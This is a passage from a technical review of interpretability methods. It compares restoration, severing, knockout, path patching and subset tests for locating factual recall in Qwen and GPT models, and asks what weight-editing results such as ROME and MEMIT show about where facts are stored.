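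For the Qwen models, the important difference is whether a module's output is replaced with zeros, as in knockout, or with corrupted values, as in severing. Knockout removes even the output that a module writes for every prompt, while mean ablation keeps the average output and severing keeps whatever the noise leaves unchanged. The knockout results of Choe and colleagues do not exclude the possibility that Qwen's later layers rely heavily on constant output from early attention. In that case, knockout would do great damage and severing very little, even if attention contributed nothing specific to the subject.

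Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so a large drop in performance after knocking out a window that contains this MLP is weak evidence that the window supplies facts.

### States that the intact model never reaches

A combination of replacement values can be unnatural even if each value comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, the clean state is (1, 0) and the corrupted state is (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the clean state and the second from the corrupted state gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

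Restoring one module combines its clean output with corrupted outputs from the other modules. Severing also mixes clean and corrupted values, because it combines a clean state with MLP outputs that the model computed from a name with added noise.

Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural states, though they did not test the restoration of whole modules. They call a departure from natural states harmless if it does not affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that the model does not use on natural inputs. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim, because a right answer recovered through such a pathway would support the claim that the restored state can produce the answer, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

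Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this can happen when an experimenter patches only one direction within a module's activations. Let v be that direction, with length 1. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, the experimenter replaces B's value along v with A's:

patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

Now suppose that v is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles, v = (d + s)/√2. The direction d is disconnected: it distinguishes the two prompts, but no later layer reads it. The direction s is dormant: it could change the answer, but it has the same value for both prompts. If A and B differ by Δ along d, the patch adds:

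(Δ/2) d + (Δ/2) s

The first term has no effect on the output. The second moves s away from the value it had for both prompts, which can produce the expected answer. If Δ is 6, the patch moves s by 3, even though the model never used s to distinguish between A and B. Patching along d alone would not work because later layers don't read d, and patching along s alone would change nothing because s has the same value for both prompts.

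An MLP's hidden layer has more dimensions than the output it writes to the residual stream, so it has many disconnected directions, which don't affect that output. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in indirect object identification and in factual recall, where they also showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple change to the MLP's weights. Such an edit can therefore change the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not those weights held the fact.

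This illusion does not arise when an experimenter restores a module's whole output, as in the Qwen studies. Both d and s then take their clean values, and s does not change. A similar problem could still arise if two modules normally cancel each other and the experimenter restores only one.

Measuring a state's distance from natural states does not reliably detect the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, that were inactive on every test prompt. Because they had planted the pathways, they knew which interventions succeeded only through them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural state scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these cases, where guessing gives 0.5. These interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

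A test of the later layers was more successful. It kept each later MLP neuron within the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent in one experiment on subject-verb agreement. That experiment excluded the directions most likely to change the answer legitimately, then searched for another that would change it, which makes hidden pathways much more likely to turn up. Restoring a whole module involves no such search. Liu and Chen did not test factual recall or noise on the subject,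 so we cannot apply the 30 per cent figure to the early attention effect.

### Settings that could reverse the verdict

Some choices change only the size of the effects. For example, dividing every result by the average total effect scales attention and MLP effects by the same factor.

Of these settings, window width is the most likely to change whether MLPs or attention appear to carry the information, because a wider window favours whichever kind of module spreads its work over more layers. The type of corruption could also change this. Corruption with an optimised constant made early attention stand out in GPT-2 XL, but comparing noise with swapped subjects shows only that the size of the MLP effect changes. The choice of score can reverse the average result when different modules matter for different facts. Using zeros instead of means as replacement values probably makes little difference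 to the ranking of large circuits, but it can reorder single modules.

Choe and colleagues used the same kind of noise and the same score for restoration and severing, so neither the noise nor the score can by itself explain why the two experiments disagreed about Qwen. But the number of layers they changed at once may well have differed. If they restored MLPs one layer at a time but severed many together, the disagreement could have arisen the same way as in the example with four MLPs.

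## Methods for reconciling conflicting results

Two experiments may still conflict even when they use the same noise, score and layers. The remaining remedies range from rewording the conclusion, which needs no further runs, to testing every combination of modules, which doubles the number of runs with each added module.

### Match the claim to the experiment

The researcher can start by writing down the exact quantity that each experiment measured and checking whether the conclusion claims more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call this quantity the estimand. They sort claims with Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

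- **Association:** two things vary together. A classifier that can read "Seattle" from a hidden state supports a claim of this kind.
- **Intervention:** changing one thing changes another, on average and under the tested conditions. Restoration, severing, noising and knockout all support such claims.
- **Counterfactual:** in this particular run, the output would have been different if the module's output had been different.

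On their reading, "mediates" describes the result of an intervention, while "stores", "encodes" and "the mechanism" suggest something stronger. Patching establishes that changing certain components changes the behaviour, but other components might do the same. Applied to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this gives:

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring early attention has a strong effect | After noise, clean attention outputs help to bring back the answer | Early attention stores the fact |
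| Severing attention removes little of the effect | A restored state needs little response from later attention at that token | Attention is unimportant to recall |
| Severing the MLPs removes most of the effect | A restored state needs the MLPs at that token to respond | The MLPs store the fact |
| Knocking out early attention lowers the objects rate | Subject-related words in the output depend on what early attention writes | The right answer depends on it |

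The claims in the middle column can all be true together, so the results contradict each other only if we accept the stronger claims. We can't determine what early attention writes by rewording the claims.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47.0 per cent when they excused wording that may be only convention, such as "the circuit". A language model did the main annotation, and agreement among seven models was only moderate. Only three of the papers were about where models hold knowledge. The study therefore provides little evidence of how common the problem is in research on factual recall.

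One view treats necessity as a counterfactual claim, which patching alone cannot support without a model of what stays fixed. This requirement seems too strict for module outputs, because the network's code and weights already specify how every activation depends on the others. An experimenter can rerun the Space Needle prompt with one corrupted output and check whether the model still answers "Seattle". The requirement is more relevant to claims about concepts, such as whether a vector represents a city.

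### Run both directions

The method that takes the next least compute is to restore and noise the same module, then report both effects and their difference, the interaction. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 56 attention and MLP modules. With ten draws of noise, restoring each module at one token takes 571 runs per fact: one clean run, plus, for each draw, one corrupted run and 56 restored runs. Noising the modules as well brings the total to 1,131.

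The replacement for a module's output must come from a real corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no prompt produces a mean activation, so replacing outputs with their means does not define an interaction. Replacing them with zeros, the usual form of knockout, fails for the same reason.

Using only restoration or only noising can miss a whole class of components. The known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. Four of its backup heads, which behave like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th under restoration but between 15th and 128th under noising. Nine other heads help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while restoration ranks only one there.

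Running both the restoring and severing tests shows that a module's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part matters, because the interaction is between the module and everything that bypasses it.

### Patch one connection at a time

Path patching narrows this down by changing what one module contributes to a single later module. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues set out the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). To test the connection from the attention module in layer k to the MLP in layer j at the last subject token, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

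1. Save the activations of the clean and corrupted runs.
2. Take the vector that the MLP reads in the corrupted run, and replace only the attention module's contribution with its clean value.
3. Compute the MLP's output from this edited vector.
4. Repeat the corrupted run with that MLP output in place. Leave the attention output itself corrupted, and let later modules respond.
5. Subtract P*[o] from the new probability of the right answer.

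If u*(j) is the vector that the MLP reads in the corrupted run, the output in step 3 is:

m̃(j) = MLP_j(u*(j) + a(k) − a*(k))

The experimenter can give one MLP the clean attention output while every other module receives the corrupted one. This edit is simple because the residual stream is a sum. It also avoids the problem of the recanting witness, the term in causal inference for a variable that lies both on the route under study and on a route around it.

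In the earlier example of one attention module that feeds four MLPs, restoring attention had an effect of 1, and freezing the MLPs removed that effect. Path patching gives an effect of 0.25 for each connection from attention to an MLP and 0 for the direct connection from attention to the output. All of attention's effect therefore passes through the MLPs, which explains both results.

The drawback is the number of connections to test. Even at a single token, a 28-layer model has 406 connections from an attention module to an MLP in the same or a later layer. Testing only those from the fourth attention layer, where Choe and colleagues found most of attention's effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, reduces the number to 25.

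Path patching can also miss connections that matter only in combination. If an MLP needs clean input from two attention modules at once, restoring either connection alone will do nothing. Nor does a large effect show whether a connection carries the subject's name or one of its attributes.

### Sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) address that blind spot in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by testing connections in both directions. They classify connections by how senders combine at the receiving module. Besides the AND and OR arrangements described earlier, they add the ADDER gate, in which each sender makes its own contribution.

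| Gate | Does noising one connection have an effect? | Does restoring one connection have an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Yes | No |
| OR | No | Yes |
| ADDER | Yes | Yes |

The procedure searches for one circuit by noising and another by restoration, then compares them. Connections found only in the noising circuit are AND connections, those found only in the restoration circuit are OR connections, and those found in both are ADDER connections. This takes roughly twice as much computation as one search.

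The order in which a search tests components can also change its result. Suppose a search by noising tests the two senders of an OR gate in turn. Corrupting the first changes nothing, so the search discards it. Corrupting the second now breaks the gate, so the search keeps it. In the reverse order, the search would keep the first sender instead, so either circuit alone would omit one of the two senders.

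Chen and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less. On indirect object identification with 30 random seeds, one search method's 5,000-connection noising circuits differed from each other by about 510 more connections, on average, than the combined circuits did.

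The gates were consistent with the heads' functions. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, one head needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that read the preceding token. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. However, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of the combined circuits hard to demonstrate.

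The labels also depend on how the search is set up. If the noising circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, it will include many ADDER connections that the smaller circuit leaves out, and the procedure will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. But in a model with many AND gates and few OR gates, the two circuits should differ in size, so making them equal could also cause errors. The proportions of the three gates varied greatly with the search method, so they are not a reliable property of the model.

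The score can also create false gates. Chen and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities for the next token, with 0 meaning no change. In the earlier example where the logit difference starts at −2, two modules each add 4. Corrupting one module gives a KL divergence of 0.11, while restoring one gives 1.52. With any threshold between those values, the procedure would label this ADDER an OR.

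In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these circuits to count conflicts between tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Counting the components that two circuits share would overstate the conflict, because a task with an OR gate can lose one sender and still work through the other. They therefore translated each circuit into logical clauses and used a solver to find the smallest set of clauses that could not all be true. Any mislabelled gate would affect the conflict count.

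For Qwen, a simple chain from attention to an MLP would appear as a series of ADDER connections, because both noising and restoration detect each link. That result would be evidence against AND and OR as explanations for the disagreement, but it would not show whether attention supplies the name or the fact.

### Test every subset

Testing in both directions still covers only two backgrounds, one almost entirely clean and one almost entirely corrupted. For a small group of components, an experimenter can test every combination of clean and corrupted states.

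In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers set all other MLP neurons in the six layers containing them to zero, except for four that influence a large share of all prompts. They then kept each of the 64 subsets active in turn and averaged the KL divergence from the intact model over 100 prompts.

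| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Testing neurons one at a time would reveal this contrast but not its cause. Testing subsets shows that the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it, and that this pair performs better than the four neurons left when those in layers 5 and 14 are removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

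Other groups are more sensitive to the removal of neurons. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The six neurons had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on the 100 prompts, so the group may look more self-contained than it is on other prompts. The experiment also tested a grammatical rule at the end of the prompt, not recall of a fact at the subject's name. Only the method carries over to factual recall, and the number of runs it needs doubles with each added module. Testing all subsets of Qwen's 28 MLPs at one token would take about 268 million runs. Combining the MLPs into four groups would reduce this to 16 runs but would hide any interaction within a group.

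### Average over contexts

A researcher who wants a single number for each module can average its effect over the possible states of the other modules. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by adding the modules one at a time, recording how much each one changes the result, and averaging those changes over all possible orders.

If the two "players" are a module and the rest of the model, there are only two orders. The module becomes clean either first, which gives the restoration effect, or last, which gives the noising effect:

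Shapley value = ½ × restoration effect + ½ × noising effect = restoration effect + ½ × INT

In the earlier example with a total effect of 0.80, the restoration effect was 0.20 and the noising effect 0.50. The module's Shapley value is 0.35. The rest of the model gets the remaining 0.45, which is its direct effect of 0.30 plus the other half of the interaction. Unlike restoration or noising effects, Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

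The same averaging hides the information needed to explain a conflict. In one of the two logit examples, restoration gave 0.762 and noising gave 0.117, and in the other the values were swapped, yet the Shapley value is 0.439 in both. Similarly, each module gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both a two-part AND circuit and a two-part OR circuit.

The value also depends on whether other modules can respond, which is where restoration and severing differ. In the chain where attention feeds an MLP, if the MLP responds freely, restoring either module brings back the whole answer, so each gets 0.5. If the experimenter keeps the MLP at its corrupted output until its turn comes, attention gets 0 and the MLP gets 1. Averaging provides no basis for choosing between these set-ups.

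Joshi and colleagues note that SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's input features, divides credit arbitrarily among features that vary together. Attention and MLP outputs at the subject's name probably vary together too, since both depend on the name.

An exact calculation for n modules takes 2ⁿ runs, so researchers would have to sample random orders unless the group is small. Each sampled order takes n + 1 runs. The result is a useful summary to report alongside the separate effects, but it doesn't replace them.

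### Report the interaction or remove it

Shapley averaging divides the interaction among the components involved, and restoration leaves it out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, like Ikram and VanderWeele, prefer to report the interaction, because trying to remove it can hide real parts of a mechanism.

In indirect object identification, for example, corrupting the prompt by swapping the two names instead of introducing new ones nearly removes the interaction. But noising then places all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, outside the top 26, including the layer 5 head that ranked second with new names.

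The case for removing the interaction is that researchers often want a description of a module that stays true regardless of what the other modules do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede that such a description would have to control for interactions, but add that the only methods guaranteed to do so require searching through combinations of modules, which is infeasible in current models.

Researchers tend to support removing interactions through their choice of method rather than by arguing for it explicitly. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig, Gehrmann and others found that the two effects were nearly equal, and the researchers then assumed there was no interaction. The assumption was reasonable there because the corrupted prompts changed only one pronoun. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure logit differences, which also removes interactions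 that arise only from converting logits to probabilities.

These positions are compatible if one distinguishes between the sources of the interaction. An interaction that disappears when effects are measured in logits reveals little about how the modules work together, so removing it loses nothing of interest. One that remains should be reported, preferably with the results of all four runs, though it may be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the interactions in GPT-2 Small because its heads have distinct functions, and they warn that interpretation may fail when a function is spread over many components. This may well be the case for an entire attention or MLP module in Qwen.

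### A proposed order of tests for Qwen

The order of the tests below is a proposal. Choe and colleagues have published some of the necessary runs, but those runs don't all use the same replacement values and score. Every test should use the same facts, noise and layers, and the score should be the difference between the logits of the right answer and a fixed wrong one. Running the tests on both LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B would show whether a result explains the difference between the two model families.

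1. **Both directions.** Restore and noise the early attention outputs at the last subject token, then do the same for the early MLPs.
2. **Restoration with a freeze.** Restore early attention again, but hold every MLP at that token at its corrupted output.
3. **Single connections.** Use path patching from early attention to each MLP at that token, and to the attention modules at later tokens.
4. **Several questions.** Repeat the second test with different questions about the same subject.
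5. **Subsets.** Divide the modules at that token into early attention, later attention, early MLPs and later MLPs. Test all 16 combinations of clean and corrupted outputs, with no group free to respond.

| Test | Outcome | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Attention's two effects are about equal | Later modules depend on attention's output, as in a simple chain |
| | Noising attention has the larger effect | Attention's output must combine with something else that the noise damages |
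| | Noising attention has a much smaller effect | An intact Qwen has a substitute, and restoration overstates its reliance on early attention |
| Restoration with a freeze | The effect disappears | Attention works through the MLPs at this token, so restoration and severing agree |
| | Most of the effect survives | Attention writes something that the model can use without those MLPs |
| Single connections | A few MLPs receive most of the effect | Those MLPs are the best candidates for looking up the fact |
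| | Many MLPs each receive a little | The MLPs share the work, so each looks weak when restored alone |
| | Most of the effect goes to later tokens | The lookup may happen after the subject's name |
| Several questions | Attention restores every answer, but only if the MLPs can respond | Attention probably supplies the name, and the MLPs supply the attributes |
| | With the MLPs frozen, attention restores some answers and not others | Attention probably writes particular attributes itself |
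| Subsets | Clean MLP outputs suffice, and clean attention outputs add nothing | Attention contributes only through the MLPs |
| | Clean attention outputs add to the effect of clean MLP outputs | Attention also writes something of its own for later tokens |

The test with several questions works best when the subject opens the prompt, as in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in". Each token in Qwen attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the subject's tokens are the same whichever question follows. An attention module there cannot select the attribute the question asks about. It must pass on the name, write several attributes in advance, or do some of each. Restoring the whole hidden state provides a baseline, since some answers will be harder to recover than others for unrelated reasons.

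If the effect persists under the freeze, the experimenter should repeat that test with attention restored only in layer 0, to rule out attributes copied from earlier MLPs as the cause.

The first two tests take only seven runs per fact and draw of noise, including the clean and corrupted runs, so it makes sense to do them before the others. With three extra questions per subject, the whole sequence takes about 60 runs per subject and draw, or around 600,000 runs on short prompts for 1,000 subjects and ten draws.

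## What editing the weights shows about where a fact is stored

A claim about where a fact is stored is a claim about weights, so editing the weights seems like a natural way to settle whether attention or MLPs store it. If MLP weights store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, editing them should be able to make the model place the tower in Paris without disturbing other facts, and editing attention weights should work less well. If attention stores the link, the reverse should hold.

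Editing weights gives weaker evidence about where a fact is stored than it seems to, both when a successful edit is taken to show that the fact was in the edited weights and when a failed edit is taken to show that it was elsewhere.

### Why most editing methods change MLPs

In 2022 Meng and colleagues followed their restoration experiments with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. ROME treats this matrix, W, as an associative memory. The key k is the vector that W receives at the last subject token. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* explains, the key encodes the subject, and the value that W returns encodes the relation and the object. ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that k returns v*. In its simplest form, the update is:

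Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives v*, while multiplying it by any key at right angles to k gives the same value as before the edit. ROME's full formula also uses statistics about other subjects to avoid changing their facts.

These edits work well in GPT-2 XL. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used ROME to edit 120 CounterFact facts at layer 17. The edits had an accuracy of 1.00 on the edited prompts and 0.80 on paraphrases, and scored 0.86 for leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

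Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed MEMIT, the successor to ROME, which spreads its changes over several MLP layers. They also tried editing attention weights in GPT-J, but this worked considerably worse than editing the MLPs. The difference agreed with their severing results. The best-known editing methods since then have changed only MLPs.

### Does restoration find the best layer to edit?

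If restoration finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layer it points to. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, restoration pointed to layers outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT edit. They measured two things for each fact and layer:

1. They restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers in the corrupted run and recorded the share of the lost probability that returned, using the token with the largest effect.
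2. They used ROME to write a false answer into one layer of the original model, and measured how much of the possible rise in that answer's probability the edit achieved.

If p is the probability of the false answer, the second measure is:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The edit was repeated separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the restoration effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger restoration effects there tended to be slightly harder to rewrite. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

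They then asked how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Restoration effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the restoration effect adds almost nothing. However, ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the poor result at that layer, and scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for restoration to explain.

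Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and replacing it with the answer the model gave after noise. In a further test, "fact forcing", the edited model must give the right answer even when noise obscures the subject. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in edit success on average. The restoration effect added at most 3.2 percentage points, and this maximum came in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as restoration.

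The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when facts were located by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), later work confirmed it in other models.

### Replies to the editing result

One reply is that restoration was useful for choosing a general region to edit. Hase and colleagues accept that it drew attention to MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when it edits using that token. Restoration results averaged over many facts can indicate a good place to edit even if differences between individual facts do not predict how well an edit works.

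Restoration effects for individual prompts may also be too unstable to predict much. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Space Needle and Seattle to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave layers 16, 12 and 20. This instability would weaken any correlation with edit success, but it also casts doubt on restoration as a way to find where a fact is stored, because rephrasing a prompt does not change the weights.

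Hase and colleagues conclude more generally that restoration tests where activations carry information about the fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A poor match between the two therefore does not refute the restoration results.

The study restored and edited only MLPs, so it also has little direct bearing on the dispute over Qwen. It shows that restoration is a poor guide to which MLP layer to edit, but it does not compare MLPs with attention.

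### An edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME succeeds at layers where restoration has little effect because an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

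The update formula shows why overriding is possible. Suppose that W holds nothing about the Space Needle, so that Wk = 0. The formula then becomes:

Ŵ = W + v*kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edited matrix still returns v* for the Space Needle's key and still gives the same outputs as before for keys at right angles to it. The edit is successful and clean, even though W contained no old fact to replace.

After an edit, the other layers may still supply the old answer. If they add 6 to the logit of "Seattle" and the edited layer adds 9 to the logit of "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though its original knowledge is intact. ROME chooses v* with the rest of the model in place, so it can make the new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can also act through a pathway that the model did not previously use for the fact.

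Many edits appear to be shallow. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites studies in which edited models gave the desired output but could not reason from the new fact. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second set of 120 edits. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's accuracy was 0.96 on the edited facts, but only 0.22 and 0.00 on two kinds of question that combine an edited fact with others. GPT-2 XL's weakness at such questions may partly explain the drop, though LLaMA2-7B did little better, with 0.20 and 0.04.

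Erasing a fact instead of replacing it may still leave its location unclear. Fine-tuning can lower the probability of "Seattle" by making a module suppress that answer, without removing the original link. An editor could instead delete whatever W returns for the Space Needle's key, but this would be a knockout limited to one subject, and as ambiguous as an ordinary knockout.

### The editing method can decide which module looks better

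In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give a clear case in which the method created the apparent location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used classifiers to pick the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A standard edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16.

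They then trained the best edit they could find for each set. The random sets did about as well as the chosen set, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five matched that result on their own. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a fact about one subject, so these results may not hold for factual recall. But comparing two locations requires an editing method that works well at both.

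MEMIT's poor results with attention in GPT-J may partly reflect such a mismatch. An MLP's hidden layer is usually several times wider than the vector that attention's output matrix reads, which makes it easier to change one subject's key without affecting others. MLP edits could therefore have fewer side effects even if both modules held the fact. Editing attention weights can still change behaviour. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.1, editing attention's output matrices changed personality-like traits more effectively than editing MLPs and damaged the text less.

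Results from Cao and colleagues' own method, MEGA, support the same point about facts. While the model runs, MEGA adjusts attention outputs and the residual stream they enter, without changing the weights. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, this gave an accuracy of 0.99 on edited prompts and 0.93 on paraphrases. Adjusting only the MLPs had limited success. If the best place to edit were the place of storage, ROME's results would imply that facts are stored in the MLPs, while MEGA's would imply that they are stored in attention and the residual stream of the same model.

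Edited models are also a rare case in which a fact's location is partly known. After a ROME edit, the new association must depend on the changed MLP matrix. But Cao and colleagues found that most of the direct increase in the new answer's probability came from attention in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs contributed very little directly.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) also found widespread changes after MEMIT edits to Gemma-2-2B. They used a second network to break the MLPs' computation into features and compared these before and after 500 edits. Even after they discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about other subjects, 14.0 per cent of the features had become more active and 3.2 per cent less active. The second network described the model less accurately after an edit, so these percentages are approximate.

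Researchers could use edited models to check restoration and severing. They could write the same new fact into the MLPs of one copy of Qwen and the attention weights of another, then run both experiments on each copy. If restoration pointed to early attention in both copies, it would be a poor guide to where the weights were changed.

### Should one edit attention in Qwen?

Choe and colleagues advise targeting attention more than MLPs when editing Qwen-based models, but they did not test this. Two later studies edited attention in Qwen2.5-7B, and neither supports the advice.

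Liu and colleagues extended MEMIT's method to attention's output matrices and edited both modules together. They used restoration to decide how to divide the update. The balance factor α is attention's share of the restoration effects, summed over the layers of both modules:

MLP weights: Ŵ = W + (1 − α)Δ

Attention weights: Ŵ = W + αΔ

Each Δ is the update calculated for that module. They set α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, editing attention in layers 2 to 4 and MLPs in layers 4 to 8. For Mistral-7B, where attention had less effect, they set it to 0.1. The table gives the percentage of successful edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions:

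| Model | Edits per batch | MEMIT, MLPs only | Both modules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 95.43 | 96.98 | 1.55 |
| | 300 | 91.44 | 93.96 | 2.52 |
| | 500 | 91.06 | 92.10 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 91.66 | 92.70 | 1.04 |
| | 300 | 84.29 | 87.75 | 3.46 |
| | 500 | 83.58 | 86.15 | 2.57 |

Editing attention as well as MLPs gave a small average gain of 1.7 points in Qwen and 2.4 in Mistral. If Qwen stored unusually many facts in attention, one would expect it to benefit more. AlphaEdit, which changes only MLPs, also beat the method that edits both in Qwen at 300 edits, scoring 94.98 per cent, but it fell behind at 500.

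Liu and colleagues also varied α. Edit success was highest at moderate values and declined when attention received more of the update. This is close to the opposite of what Choe and colleagues recommend. The small gain at moderate values might come from attention holding part of the facts, or just from spreading the change over more layers and matrices. An MLP-only edit that also covered layers 2 and 3 would help distinguish these explanations.

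Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, compared a wider range of locations by fine-tuning one at a time in LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 ZsRE facts. In every layer, they tried the attention module, the MLP, each of two matrices within the MLP, and the whole layer. Nearly every location gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts, as one would expect if edits can override facts from almost anywhere.

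The locations differed more in how well edits carried over to paraphrases and how much they harmed the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues prioritized preserving those abilities. In Qwen, they chose the MLP output matrix in layer 6, where edits succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the original prompts and 83.4 per cent of paraphrases. They chose the MLP output matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral. They did not choose attention alone for any of the three models.

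These results are a reason to start with MLPs when editing Qwen, perhaps with a smaller change to attention. They are compatible with the finding that Qwen relies on early attention for recall, because a module can be essential to recall and still be inconvenient to edit.

Even a successful attention edit would not show what it had changed. The edit might make attention at "le" write the name of the Eiffel Tower, and the MLPs would then retrieve "Paris" from unedited weights. Asking when the Space Needle opened would help detect this, since the answer would change from 1962 to 1889. MLP edits need the same check. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 0.27 on a test of whether other answers about the edited subject stayed the same. If the location changed but the opening date did not, the edit would have changed one attribute. That would show that Qwen's attention weights can hold such a fact, but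 not whether they held the original one.
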